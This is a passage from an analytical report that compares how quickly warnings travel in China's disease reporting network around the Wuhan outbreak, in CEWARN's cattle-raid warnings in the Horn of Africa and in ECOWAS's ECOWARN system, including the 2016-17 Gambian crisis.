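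There was a reason for the extra checks, since most reported cases of unexplained pneumonia had other causes. Of the 236 cases from 2005 and 2006 that Wang and colleagues list, investigators traced 176 to other causes, including 34 mistaken reports and 50 cases of ordinary pneumonia, and were still investigating another 34. But 21 were avian flu and 5 were pneumonic plague, so at least 11% of the cases were diseases that might have justified an emergency response. That is far higher than the 1.42% from the statistical alerts, and suggests that unexplained pneumonia deserved a faster route than it had.

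Yang (2026), a political scientist at the University of Chicago, explains in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that local disease control centres reported in practice to the health commission and government of their own city or province. Yang argues that the network was a technical fix inside a political system that still filtered bad news at each level. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* notes that China CDC had no power to order a response, so a direct report would have reached an agency that could only advise.

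### Wuhan, 27 December to 20 January

The network's weaknesses were not obvious in 2019. That July, the National Health Commission, which runs China's health system, rehearsed reporting and testing for an imported coronavirus in a national exercise. A few months earlier, China CDC's director, George Gao, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, because the surveillance network was so good.

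In December, doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 27 December a Wuhan hospital reported several cases to the disease control centre of Jianghan district. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises the government's 2020 white paper, whose account begins with this report. By the same day, Vision Medicals, a private laboratory, had assembled most of the genome of a virus that closely resembled SARS, and it alerted Wuhan officials, according to The Standard's *Virus genome wrapped in secrecy*.

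Over the next three days, the warning spread outside the official route. The Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020) records that Wuhan's health commission sent "urgent notices" about the cases to the city's hospitals on 30 December. Somebody leaked them online, and doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, discussed the cases in chat groups. Yang writes that Gao first heard of the outbreak that day through social media, because no formal report had reached China CDC's leadership.

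The World Health Organization (WHO) also learned indirectly. On 31 December its staff in Geneva saw a machine-translated Chinese media report on ProMED, an American website that collects early news of outbreaks. They told WHO's China office to ask the government to verify it. The China office had meanwhile found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the Wuhan commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021).

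COVID-19 entered the direct reporting system much later. *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks* gives 20 January as the date the government added it, while *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* gives 14 January. Both may be right, since the earlier date could refer to a technical change and Yang gives 20 January as the day the disease became legally notifiable.

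| Who learned, or what changed | Date | Route | Days after the hospital's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jianghan district disease control centre | 27 December | Hospital report | 0 |
| Director of China CDC | 30 December | Social media | 3 |
| WHO | 31 December | Wuhan commission's website and ProMED | 4 |
| Direct reporting system includes the disease | 14 or 20 January | National decision | 18 or 24 |
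| Public learns that the virus spreads between people | 20 January | National announcement | 24 |

### Delay in reporting or delay in acting

There are two explanations for the lost time. Changhao (2025), in *COVID-19 and China's Newly Revised Infectious Diseases Law*, a newsletter on Chinese legislation, attributes it mainly to key people in the health system of Hubei, the province around Wuhan, who either failed to report the virus promptly to the central authorities or obstructed reports. Yang agrees that the formal channel failed but argues that the authorities had plenty of information by New Year's Eve, including several genome sequences from different laboratories. On 1 January, Wuhan closed the food market linked to the early cases. Officials then relied too heavily on the idea that people were catching the virus from animals there, and gave too little weight to signs that it was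 spreading between people.

The dates support Yang for the period after 30 December. National health leaders knew of the cluster within three days of the hospital's report, and national laboratories were working on the virus by 1 to 3 January. A formal report through the direct system on 27 December would have saved about three days at that stage. The other three weeks fall into the warning-response gap.

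The local tier kept controlling information after the alarm had been raised. According to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*, the Wuhan commission did not give complete data to the expert groups that the National Health Commission sent to the city. Five of its briefings before 11 January claimed that no medical worker had caught the disease and that there was no evidence of spread between people. On 20 January, the third expert group announced that medical workers had been infected and that the disease was spreading between people. If Beijing had had access to a database of every patient, it might have seen the infections among medical staff much earlier. Direct reporting is therefore useful even after the first warning, because it lets national officials check local claims.

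Higher tiers also held information back. The Standard reports that the National Health Commission issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish about the virus. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang on 3 January for spreading allegedly false statements. Some of the correction came from outside the reporting chain. Yang credits experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, who recognised the risk of spread between people relatively early, and the cases that Thailand and Japan detected in mid-January.

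China's official account is quite different. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* repeats the claim that the government reported the epidemic as soon as possible, promptly informed WHO, the United States and other countries, and published the genome. Parts of this are accurate. Gao told the director of the US CDC about the outbreak on 3 January, and China shared the genome with WHO on 11 January. However, WHO had asked about the outbreak before Gao's call, and a team led by a Shanghai professor posted the sequence first. Vision Medicals had assembled most of the genome 15 days earlier.

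The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international inquiry that WHO set up at the request of its member states, took a position between the two, though closer to the critics. It found "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly", as TheJournal.ie (2021) reported. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that the Panel also criticised WHO, the tier above China, for taking a month from the first alarm to declare an international emergency on 30 January. Singh, McNab and colleagues compiled the Panel's chronology for *The Lancet* and compared events with each side's legal duties. The Panel concluded from the chronology that local, national and international bodies all needed to raise the alarm faster.

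### The 24-hour duty to notify WHO

Those duties come from the International Health Regulations of 2005, a binding agreement among nearly all countries. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that a government must report a potential international health emergency to WHO within 24 hours of determining that one exists.

Governments must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. They must also notify WHO of any other event that officials judge to meet at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

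The weakness of the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO is that it starts only after the government's own assessment, so a government that takes two weeks to decide what it has found can still meet it. The Wuhan virus resembled SARS but was a different virus, so the rule that even a single case of SARS must be reported didn't clearly apply, and officials had to judge whether to notify. A deadline that started when a city office first heard of an unexplained cluster would be harder to postpone, but WHO would also receive many more false alarms.

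The Regulations partly make up for this by letting WHO use unofficial sources and ask governments to verify them. In this case, that route worked within a day. On 4 January WHO announced that China "has reported" the cluster, without making clear whether the government had volunteered the report or was answering WHO's question.

### What Chinese law has changed

The National Health Commission published a draft revision of the infectious disease law in October 2020, but the legislature did not adopt the final version, the National People's Congress' *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2025), until 30 April 2025. It took effect that September. Yang attributes much of the delay to the zero-COVID policy, which occupied the leadership until late 2022 and relied for its legitimacy more on success stories than on a review of early mistakes.

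The revised law closes the gap for unlisted diseases by covering sudden diseases of unknown cause. An official quoted in China Daily's *Public health system to be enhanced* (2025) said that hospitals must report these through the online direct system. The deadline is two hours. Changhao lists further changes that affect reporting. Nobody may interfere with a report, and local governments, health departments, disease control centres and hospitals that do so face penalties. People who lawfully report a disease are protected from liability even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

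The law also lets lower tiers act sooner. County governments may now issue warnings about possible emergencies, a power the infectious disease law used to reserve for provincial and national authorities. When a new or unexplained disease appears, local governments may impose the strictest class of controls first, a decision that previously belonged to the State Council, China's cabinet. These changes reduce the number of tiers the response has to wait for, while the two-hour rule speeds up reporting.

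A separate law on public health emergencies, in effect since November 2025, gives reporters similar protection. That month, the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, an agency founded in 2021 with more authority than China CDC, told provinces to open hotlines and online channels where the public can report suspected outbreaks. In February 2026 it announced rewards for the first people and institutions to report a major outbreak. Its December 2025 surveillance rules also cover fever clinic visits and online medicine sales, which can rise before any doctor has made a diagnosis.

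Some of the old route remains, because hospitals send these early, unconfirmed signals to their local disease control centre, which is still part of a system that local governments oversee. The agency's trial rules of July 2025, *传染病疫情预警管理办法(试行)* (国家疾控局, 2025), also require a disease control department that wants a government warning to go through the health department to the government at its own level, but disease control centres may advise the public about health risks themselves.

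Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Wuhan, but expects the first uncertain days to remain the hardest part because officials will still fear being blamed, even though the law can forbid concealment. The new protection for people who report lawfully may not have helped Li Wenliang, since he had warned his colleagues in a private chat group.

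## CEWARN: warnings of cattle raids in the Horn of Africa

The Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism (CEWARN) collects warnings of armed cattle raids and of clashes over water and pasture near the borders of the Horn of Africa. A warning can go from a village to a national unit, then to a regional office in Addis Ababa and, in rare cases, to a meeting of heads of state. Health offices often have days or weeks to stop an outbreak, but raiders can drive a stolen herd across a border within hours. CEWARN's speed is much less well documented than that of the German or Chinese systems. The two fullest studies of CEWARN rely mostly on interviews, and neither uses dated records to measure delays.

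### Why the governments started with cattle

CEWARN belongs to the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), whose eight members are Djibouti, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Uganda. Governments founded IGAD's predecessor in 1986 to deal with drought, and IGAD dates its wider role in peace and security to 1995. At a summit in Khartoum in 2000, the governments decided to create a warning system. They agreed a protocol in 2002, and CEWARN began operating in 2003.

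Pastoralists, who live from their herds and move them in search of water and grass, inhabit up to 70% of the region's land, according to *Anticipate and prevent violent conflicts* (Rural 21, 2012), an article by CEWARN's press officer. Communities have long raided each other's cattle, often to replace animals lost in a drought. Assault rifles made the raids far deadlier, and some raiders began to steal for profit. With too few police to protect them, many communities armed themselves and took revenge. According to IGAD's account on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, pastoral conflict had been a low priority until then.

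Cross-border raids were a natural starting point for CEWARN because they troubled two governments at once. If armed men from Ethiopia kill herders in Kenya and take the cattle home, Kenyan police cannot follow them, and the two governments may end up in a dispute neither wanted. *CEWARN's Strategy Framework and Civil Society Partnership*, an ACCORD study by Michael Aeby based on 20 interviews, explains that the founders chose conflicts that required cooperation and hoped early success would win the governments' confidence.

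CEWARN had few conflicts other than cattle raids to work on. Conflicts within a single country fell outside its mandate, and Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, attributes CEWARN's absence from wars between members and from major civil wars to complicated politics within IGAD. For its first ten years, CEWARN therefore worked in three border areas, the Karamoja cluster (Ethiopia, Kenya, South Sudan and Uganda), the Somali cluster (Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia) and the Dikhil cluster (Djibouti and Ethiopia).

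### One report, from the monitor upwards

Reynolds and Wepundi (2016) evaluated CEWARN for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), one of its main funders. In *A Performance Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Sustainability*, they reconstructed the route a report took until mid-2014.

The first tier consisted of field monitors, local people who were paid to watch for trouble and often worked for community organisations. They filed incident reports about particular events, such as raids, and situation reports about general conditions in their area. CEWARN gave monitors in the most remote places high-frequency radios.

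The monitor first took each report to the local peace committee, which brought together district officials, security officers, religious and traditional leaders, women's representatives and community groups. If the committee thought the threat was serious and was able to deal with it, it planned and carried out a response. The response might be talks between elders or, in many cases, a police or army operation arranged by the officials on the committee.

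The monitor or the committee escalated the matter only if local resources were too small or the response needed approval from above. The next tier was the national Conflict Early Warning and Response Unit, which sits in a ministry or a vice-president's office and is supposed to include the government, parliament, the police, the army and civil society. The unit could organise a national response, again often with police or soldiers. If it needed help from a neighbouring country, it turned to the CEWARN office in Addis Ababa. That office could refer politically sensitive conflicts to IGAD's headquarters in Djibouti, which has access to ministers and heads of state.

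Meanwhile, the same report went to the national research institute, usually a non-governmental body, where an analyst checked the monitor's information, wrote recommendations and loaded the data into CEWARN's software for the office in Addis Ababa. The institute could also go straight to the national unit when it saw tension rising across several districts that each looked quiet, a pattern a single monitor couldn't see.

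Only the governments and their local officials could order police or soldiers to move. ACCORD notes that CEWARN takes no action of its own. Its office could inform, advise, bring people together and pay for some activities.

Reynolds and Wepundi asked people involved in the system how long each kind of response took:

| Who responded | What they could do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Local peace committee | Hold talks, agree a local settlement, arrange for police or soldiers through the officials on the committee | Same day |
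| National unit | Organise a national response | A matter of days |
| CEWARN office, without money | Connect officials on both sides of a border | About a week |
| CEWARN office, with money | Pay for a response | Months |

These are estimates of what the system could do when it worked well. The estimate of a week for the CEWARN office assumes the right staff were at their desks, but alerts could go unattended for long periods when they were travelling or on leave. This delay is the waiting time W from the first section, and it was apparently long at the tier with the fewest people. The interviews took place between August and October 2015, more than a year after much of the system had stopped, so interviewees were estimating from memory.

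The second route was much slower. Officials in the member states said they waited months for analysis of the data they sent to Addis Ababa. They could not recall any case in the later years in which the CEWARN office was the first to identify the need for an urgent response. The office was fairly good at connecting governments that already knew about a raid, but not at discovering raids itself.

### A Sunday evening in August

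Rural 21 describes a case in which CEWARN's director, away at a staff retreat, received a text message from the coordinator in Kenya at seven on a Sunday evening. Field monitors had reported that armed men, probably from a neighbouring community in Ethiopia, had killed 22 Kenyan herders and driven their cattle over the border. The monitors, the two national coordinators and the director exchanged texts, calls and emails, and in less than two hours they heard that senior officials in both capitals had been briefed and were acting. Within four days, the authorities had arrested the attackers, seized their weapons and recovered the cattle, and local officials helped organise a handover ceremony.

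The press officer based this story on a real event but wrote it to present CEWARN's work. The article doesn't say how much time passed between the attack and the first text message, so the two hours cover only the upper part of the chain. That is still much shorter than the "week or so" that Reynolds and Wepundi heard about, probably because the national coordinators and the regional director were in the same conversation. On paper the report would climb from one tier to the next, but this was close to parallel notification.

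It was also a response to a raid that had already taken place. The early warning was about a possible revenge attack, and nobody can know whether one would have happened otherwise.

### Raids prevented and raids missed

In CEWARN's best-known case of prevention, in 2007, a field monitor stopped about 100 warriors of the Pokot, a pastoral people in Kenya, from crossing into Uganda to attack its security forces. The Better Evidence Project's *Reducing Armed Conflict In The Horn Of Africa With Peace Infrastructure* takes the case from a 2009 book published by the OECD. If the account is right, the monitor both detected the danger and ended it, without involving any higher tier.

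Rural 21 reports that violent incidents fell sharply along the Kenya–Uganda and Ethiopia–Kenya–Somalia borders. Reynolds and Wepundi also found a significant fall on the Ethiopian–Kenyan border in CEWARN's and the national units' own data. Four of the five people they asked about Karamoja said that the region had become much more stable and that raids and firearms had become much rarer. However, Uganda was running a long disarmament campaign there at the same time. The army used monitors' reports to decide where to collect weapons, so CEWARN may deserve some of the credit, but the fall doesn't show that warnings of particular raids arrived in time. The Better Evidence Project rates the impact of the whole programme as "Limited" but also states that CEWARN contributed to a significant reduction in armed conflict.

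Judging CEWARN requires knowing how many warnings came before a real raid, how many were false alarms, and how many raids came without a warning, but these counts are missing. Reynolds and Wepundi suggest that CEWARN may have saved hundreds or thousands of lives, but they call the reduction in deaths difficult to quantify. They asked IGAD in writing for basic data on progress against its plans and never received any, despite several reminders. The published cases almost certainly overstate the success rate, because an annual report is more likely to describe a raid that a monitor prevented than one that everybody missed.

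False alarms may have mattered less than in China, where county staff had to check each alert from a computer, because a peace committee that hears a rumour can send someone to ask. But local reports can also be wrong, and ACCORD cites earlier studies that found biased reporting, poor training and too much information for monitors to handle. Some communities accused their monitors of betraying them, and at least one monitor was killed in Uganda.

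### The Rapid Response Fund

CEWARN's Rapid Response Fund was meant to pay for urgent action, such as transport for elders to a peace meeting. Reynolds and Wepundi found that it was too slow to do so. Getting money from it took months in the fastest case anyone could recall, while interviewees thought an effective response to a raid had to come within hours or days. The fund was more useful for slower projects that gave communities reasons to keep the peace, such as a shared market, although even these ran late. The evaluators suggested renaming it the Response Assistance and Research Fund.

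CEWARN tried to shorten the delay by leaving a standing sum of about $10,000 with each national unit. This removed a tier from the first payment only, because the unit had to account for its spending before it could receive more, which remained a constant problem. Donors had put no new money into the fund since 2012.

CEWARN had similar trouble with its other income. USAID had awarded its office $1.6 million, but only $500,000 had arrived by August 2015. The money came through IGAD, and USAID held it back because IGAD's drought programme was late with its accounts. CEWARN's director met USAID more than 15 times between September 2013 and June 2014, and the approval came in January 2015. A warning could get from a herder to two capitals in an evening, but the money had to pass through each tier in turn and be audited at every one.

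Governments filled part of the gap by paying for police and soldiers themselves, usually without reporting the cost to CEWARN. This was quick, but because community groups could not get money at short notice, the authorities relied more on armed force than they needed to, which worried many interviewees. Reynolds and Wepundi proposed that one financial body in each country hold the money and that the national unit be able to release it for urgent responses, with accounts due every quarter. Checks would then come after the response and no longer delay it.

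### The disconnect between villages and capitals

In *Systemic Disconnects* (2010), the peace researchers Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel argue that regional organisations fail to use their early-warning systems because local events and high-level decisions are disconnected. A monitor reports a quarrel at a well, but no procedure leads ministers, who decide on diplomacy between states, to act on the report. If Wulf and Debiel are right, more monitors and better software will not help much, because the delay comes after the warning arrives.

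At CEWARN's upper levels, analysis took months to return, and the office in Addis Ababa hardly ever started an urgent response. According to ACCORD, CEWARN's director evaluates a warning and may send it to the director of IGAD's peace and security division and to IGAD's executive secretary, who may then decide to inform the member states. Each of these officials can stop the warning. Interviewees wanted standard procedures to prevent bottlenecks and ensure that politically inconvenient warnings also get through.

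But the disconnect did much less damage locally, because the first response didn't depend on the higher levels. Reynolds and Wepundi heard of several cases in which communities organised a response on the day the warning came. Local officials could also act across a border without the regional office. In August 2015, when CEWARN's monitors had been out of work for close to a year, violence broke out between communities on the border of Kenya and South Sudan, and raiders allegedly killed a Kenyan police officer. The two local administrations held a joint meeting to calm the situation, and a court later sentenced three suspects to a year in prison. This is evidence that local bodies can contain a conflict on their own, but it doesn't show that they can foresee one, because they responded only after the officer was killed.

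The distance between village and capital is only part of the explanation. In the case of the 22 herders, the news crossed that distance in one evening, and both governments wanted to prevent a quarrel. Governments behaved differently when a warning concerned their own politics. Kenya extended the system to election violence and eventually covered nearly the whole country, but it did not formally pass the election reports beyond its national unit, even though the tiers were organised as before. Wulf and Debiel's argument is therefore strongest for slow and political conflicts, and even there a government's unwillingness may matter more than a missing link.

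The local tier could act quickly without the regional office's permission, but it depended on the office's money. In 2014, while preparing a new system, CEWARN let the monitors' contracts lapse before the system was ready or the funding had arrived. By the time of the evaluation, data collection had been stopped for four to five months in Ethiopia and for close to a year in South Sudan and Uganda. The peace committees also worked less well because they depended on the monitors for information. Kenya did better because its national unit had hired its own monitors with help from the UN Development Programme.

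### From local raids to national forecasts

The new system followed a strategy that IGAD adopted in 2012, which expanded CEWARN's scope from cattle raids to the economic, environmental, political, security and social causes of conflict in every member state. The monitors in the three border areas had cost $0.6 million a year, and CEWARN could not have afforded to cover whole countries in the same way. It turned instead to automated monitoring of the news media and to networks of up to 60 reporters per country, most of them staff of non-governmental organisations. It also replaced the single research institute in each country with groups of specialised ones, 45 in total, each of which now sends a quarterly report to CEWARN and the national unit.

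ACCORD's interviewees described mixed results. The institutes improved the analysis, but the reporters were mostly in cities and could add little about events in the countryside. Tired reporters began to enter inaccurate information, partly because CEWARN expected their organisations to find their own funding, while the organisations expected CEWARN to pay. Reporters now mainly check and explain what the media monitoring finds. The response side had been the strongest part of the old system, but it weakened, and CEWARN has been trying to revive it.

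The present system also works to a slower timetable. CEWARN (2025) announced that the heads of six national units had met in Kenya that December to refine a report on conflict trends and scenarios for 2025 and 2026, which would go to the member states' permanent secretaries during 2026. Such a forecast can inform policy on land or elections, but it can't help a herder whose neighbours are gathering for a raid that night. A system designed to produce these forecasts doesn't need people who can respond to a raid that quickly.

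### What the higher tiers add

Reynolds and Wepundi conclude that the lowest tier that can deal with a problem effectively should respond, and that only the remaining problems should go up. No peace committee could have solved the problem of uneven disarmament, for example. Uganda disarmed its herders over many years, but Kenya did so only for a time and South Sudan not at all, which left the disarmed communities exposed to armed neighbours across the border. The evaluators credit CEWARN's office with much of the lasting success in preventing renewed conflict in the border areas, because it brought the governments together and helped them coordinate. It also trained the national units and gave them a common method, so that Kenyan and Ethiopian officials could compare reports.

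A regional tier could also let warnings bypass a government that is itself a party to the conflict. If a governor's allies are arming one community, a report that must pass through the governor's office will probably go no further. Part of CEWARN's design addressed this danger by having monitors work outside the state's intelligence services, and people were more willing to talk to them than to officials. CEWARN has also referred matters to IGAD's headquarters, formally or informally, and Reynolds and Wepundi write that IGAD has largely handled the conflicts in South Sudan and Somalia in this way.

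Yet a report has usually needed the government's consent to leave the country. IGAD's founding agreement commits its members to non-interference in each other's internal affairs, and IGAD has no authority to act against the wishes of any of them. Security officials on the national units' committees tended to monitor the information leaving the country and contributed little of their own. When CEWARN planned to collect warnings directly from the public by text message, officials in some countries objected, and some said it would be illegal for telephone companies to take part. Governments must also approve the organisations that supply reporters. This puts outspoken organisations at a disadvantage and, according to the organisations' representatives, encourages the others to censor themselves.

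The governments have a serious argument for this control, since their neighbours may be rivals or may shelter rebels, and a database in another country could reveal where their police are weak. Reynolds and Wepundi largely accept this argument. They think governments would stop trusting IGAD if it became much less bureaucratic, and that pushing for sensitive data could lead some to abandon the shared system for some kinds of conflict. They recommend that CEWARN concentrate for now on communal conflicts that cross a border or could spread across one, and that it welcome national systems like Kenya's, which use the same methods and could be connected later if the government agrees. West Africa's regional system, ECOWARN, later added its own national centres.

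The compromise preserves fast warnings about cattle raids, where the governments' interests mostly align. It does little to protect people threatened by their own government, because the first office that can suppress a warning is still a national office.

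## ECOWARN: a regional system that added national centres

ECOWARN, West Africa's regional early-warning network, originally had its monitors report directly to a centre in Abuja, the Nigerian capital, without going through a national office. In the Horn of Africa, by contrast, a warning has usually needed a government's consent to leave the country. ECOWARN's warnings reached Abuja, but too often nobody acted on them, and in 2014 the region's governments decided to add national centres that would both warn and respond.

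### From the monitor to the heads of state

ECOWARN is the early-warning network of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and has been running since 2003. ECOWAS was founded in 1975 as an economic bloc and took on a security role during the civil conflicts of the 1990s. It had 15 members until Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left. A 1999 protocol created an observation centre at ECOWAS headquarters, which collects information and reports to the head of the organisation, now called the President of the ECOWAS Commission.

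Gnanguênon (2018), in *Afrique de l'Ouest*, describes how ECOWARN worked, drawing on interviews in Abuja, Cotonou and Lomé. The system had 77 monitors, seven in Nigeria and five in each other member country. Most came from universities and research institutes. One in each country was the national coordinator of the West Africa Network for Peacebuilding (WANEP), which links more than 550 civil-society organisations. Monitors filled in a 66-indicator online form every week and could report an incident at any time. Four zone offices, each covering three or four countries, supported the centre in Abuja. Analysts there checked the reports against other sources and wrote them up, with recommendations, for the President of the Commission, who dealt directly with the heads of state.

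ECOWARN's monitors sent their reports to analysts who could not send anyone to respond, whereas monitors in the Horn first took theirs to a local peace committee, which could send elders or police the same day. ECOWARN's reports passed through few tiers, but any response had to wait for all of them and then for the presidents to decide (the time A in the first section's sum).

Sending the first report could also be slow. A civil-society representative in Lomé told Gnanguênon that people sometimes waited half a day for a network connection while the situation got worse. Monitors complained that they heard almost nothing back about what Abuja had done with their alerts.

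### The 2013 review and the national centres

ECOWAS's *Information Collection Form for Departments and Directorates* reports that a 2013 review of the system's first ten years found "a significant gap between alert and response", with alerts not leading effectively to early action. The finding is credible because an organisation has little reason to invent its own failures. But ECOWAS's summary gives neither the number of alerts nor the length of the delays, so it is unclear whether the gap was usually days or months.

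In July 2014 the heads of state agreed to set up a national centre in every member country, and ministers adopted the detailed rules in December 2015. Each centre has a director from the government and five analysts, who cover crime, security, governance and human rights, health, and the environment. Two liaison officers represent WANEP and ECOWAS. The centre warns the government, proposes a response, finds the people who can carry it out, and checks that they do. A board led by the vice-president or prime minister supervises the centre. It includes the ministers of the interior, defence, finance, justice and foreign affairs and a representative of the main opposition party.

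The national centres were meant to reduce the number of tiers a response has to wait for, even though they add a new body to the system. Suppose two villages are about to fight over a grazing route. Under the old design, the monitor's report went to the regional office in Abuja, and any regional response then had to pass through the President of the Commission and the national government to reach an official near the villages. With a national centre, the report can go from the monitor to the centre and then to the ministry that employs that official. The regional office still receives the data, but the villages don't have to wait for that office to respond. ECOWAS (2026) describes the purpose of the national systems as bringing warning closer to decision-making and decision-making closer to action.

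A national centre saves time only if its members have the authority to decide. Civil-society groups in Togo told Gnanguênon that the authorities tend to send delegates who have no power to respond and must wait for orders from their superiors. A centre staffed this way adds another check and another wait, and the decision itself takes as long as before.

The centres were also slow to open. The first opened in Bamako, Mali, in late 2017, more than three years after the decision, and four more followed in 2018. In summer 2018 ECOWAS also shortened the upper part of the chain. The warning directorate, whose reports had gone through the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, now came directly under the Commission's Vice-President. In August 2022 ECOWAS brought its political, peacekeeping and humanitarian directorates into a joint working group with the analysts, WANEP and the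 national centres. ECOWAS (2022) presented the group as a way to bridge the gap between warning and response, which the review had identified nine years earlier.

### 26,000 reports a year

According to ECOWAS's *ECOWARN et la sécurité des frontières* (2026), a presentation to a workshop in Dakar, ECOWARN has 74 monitors in 12 countries, with eight in Nigeria and six in each of the others. In 2025 they filed more than 26,000 event reports and 1,475 situation reports.

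Event reports average about 71 a day. The directorate has five analysts, one for each theme, so each would have about 20 to read every working day. They also use software that collects news from more than 1,000 online sources. The situation reports are supposed to be weekly, but 74 monitors filing one a week would have produced about 3,850, so either the monitors share the work or they often skip a week.

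Most event reports are probably not warnings. Border areas accounted for 47.1% of events in 2025, and only a third of those border events were incidents such as armed attacks, homicides and accidents. The rest were arrests, action against trafficking, or preventive work such as community campaigns. These records are useful for analysis, but including them makes the figure of 26,000 a poor measure of how much danger the system detected.

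ECOWAS's counts of the national centres differ. According to its information form, 12 of the 15 have been launched. In July 2024, ECOWAS (2024) listed 11 as operational, in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. Eight remained after Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the bloc, and ECOWAS (2026) describes Cabo Verde's new centre as the ninth. On these lists, Benin, Senegal and Togo still have no centre.

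A centre described as "operational" may still be fairly weak. In September 2024 The Gambia's vice-president was still promising his country's centre the legal backing it needed, according to ECOWAS (2024). Onyinye Onwuka, then acting head of the warning directorate, said in PSC Report's *ECOWAS reinforces early warning frameworks amid integrated security threats* that the centres were not all at the same level and reported a lack of dedicated funding.

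### What officials and outsiders say about speed

ECOWAS's own assessments are mixed. The Dakar presentation concludes that the alert chain works and is getting stronger. Onwuka said that the centres had improved the flow of information and the reporting of local conflicts and election tensions, but that the gap between alert and response remained. Her successor, Nanténé Coulibaly Seck, asked members of the ECOWAS Parliament to monitor whether governments use alerts and recommendations in their policies, according to allAfrica's *La Commission de la CEDEAO veut impulser un partenariat régional*. None of these statements includes the time from alert to action. The admissions probably deserve more weight than the praise, since officials have an interest in the system's reputation.

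There is less outside evidence. Gnanguênon thought in 2018 that it was too early to judge the first centres. Haken, Taft Nasri and Reece (2024), in *Linking Early Warning and Early Response Networks in West Africa*, a report for the US Institute of Peace, found the Ivorian centre fully staffed, well connected and strong in analysis. Their research came from the Fund for Peace, which had worked with ECOWAS's warning directorate, so it isn't entirely independent. Practitioners told them it was very difficult to determine how much any particular alert, briefing or town-hall meeting had done to prevent violence. Unlike the research on German disease notices, neither study timed the steps between a report and a response.

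Haken and colleagues give an example of the short route the centres are supposed to create. In 2018, two groups in western Côte d'Ivoire were preparing to clash over religion. Volunteers for a state observatory of social cohesion reported it, and the local prefect intervened early enough to prevent a confrontation. The observatory is separate from ECOWARN, but its volunteers reached an official with authority over the area without going through Abuja. Côte d'Ivoire has since begun building a similar local network for its national centre, with 420 contact people in a pilot region.

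### The Gambia, May 2016 to January 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994. In April 2016 the main opposition party led protests for political reform. Security forces arrested dozens of people, and three allegedly died in custody, including the party's youth leader. Over the next three months two missions warned of trouble at December's presidential election. *In Defense of Democracy* (Odigie, 2017) and *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (Hartmann, 2017) give the dates of what followed.

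| Date | What happened | Days before or after Jammeh rejected the result |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 May 2016 | Joint mission of ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN; Jammeh refuses to see it | 218 before |
| 14–15 July | ECOWAS fact-finding mission reports intimidation, unlawful arrests and unequal access to state media | 147 before |
| 2 December | Electoral commission declares the opposition's Adama Barrow the winner; Jammeh accepts defeat | 7 before |
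| 9 December | Jammeh rejects the result | 0 |
| 10 December | ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN jointly call on the government to respect the vote | 1 after |
| 13 December | Four West African leaders meet Jammeh, who refuses to give way | 4 after |
| 17 December | ECOWAS summit resolves to uphold the result and puts troops on standby | 8 after |
| 18 January 2017 | Jammeh's term ends; troops move towards the border | 40 after |
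| 19 January | Barrow takes the oath in Senegal; troops enter The Gambia, then halt for talks | 41 after |
| 21 January | Jammeh goes into exile | 43 after |

The routing of reports doesn't explain why the first period looks slow. The President of the ECOWAS Commission, whom ECOWARN's analysts briefed, led the May mission himself and saw the problem in the capital seven months before the crisis. ECOWAS then decided that the election would be too unfair to observe. It tried to send four experts, including early-warning specialists, to reinforce its office in Banjul, but the government refused to accredit them, saying the request had come too late.

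It also isn't clear what an earlier response would have looked like. The July mission warned of an unfair election that would keep Jammeh in power, but the crisis began because he lost. ECOWAS's 2001 protocol on democracy allows sanctions when democracy is "abruptly brought to an end", a phrase that would have been hard to apply to intimidation before a vote. The warning was accurate about the government's behaviour, but it didn't give ECOWAS's leaders a clear reason to use force.

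The response was much faster after 9 December, when Jammeh announced his change of mind in a speech, so presidents across the region could learn of it without waiting for a monitor, an analyst or a commissioner. ECOWAS answered the next day and had a military threat ready in eight days. The next 32 days, until troops moved, were not simply lost time, because Jammeh remained the lawful president until 18 January and ECOWAS continued to mediate. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, in *Conflict Averted Without Anyone Firing a Shot*, describes the regional action as timely.

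Hartmann attributes the success to four conditions. ECOWAS had a legal mandate to protect democracy in a member state, its forces could have coped with the small Gambian army, Jammeh had no powerful friends, and Nigeria and Senegal were clearly willing to commit troops. None of these conditions concerns how quickly information travelled. The episode is therefore good evidence that ECOWAS can act within days when its leaders want to and the opponent is weak, but poor evidence for the value of ECOWARN, whose reports the leaders hardly needed by then. Several people whom Gnanguênon interviewed praised the outcome, but she found that nobody really knew what ECOWAS had done to prevent the conflict.

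### Warnings that cost governments something

Most of what ECOWARN monitors is less visible than a president refusing to leave office. Gnanguênon found internal delays that had little to do with sovereignty. Decisions were concentrated in the President of the Commission, directorates didn't share information, and analysts got no feedback on whether their reports were useful. A 2017 study suggested that senior readers lost interest partly because the reports seemed written for the general public. Better routing and reports could reduce these delays.

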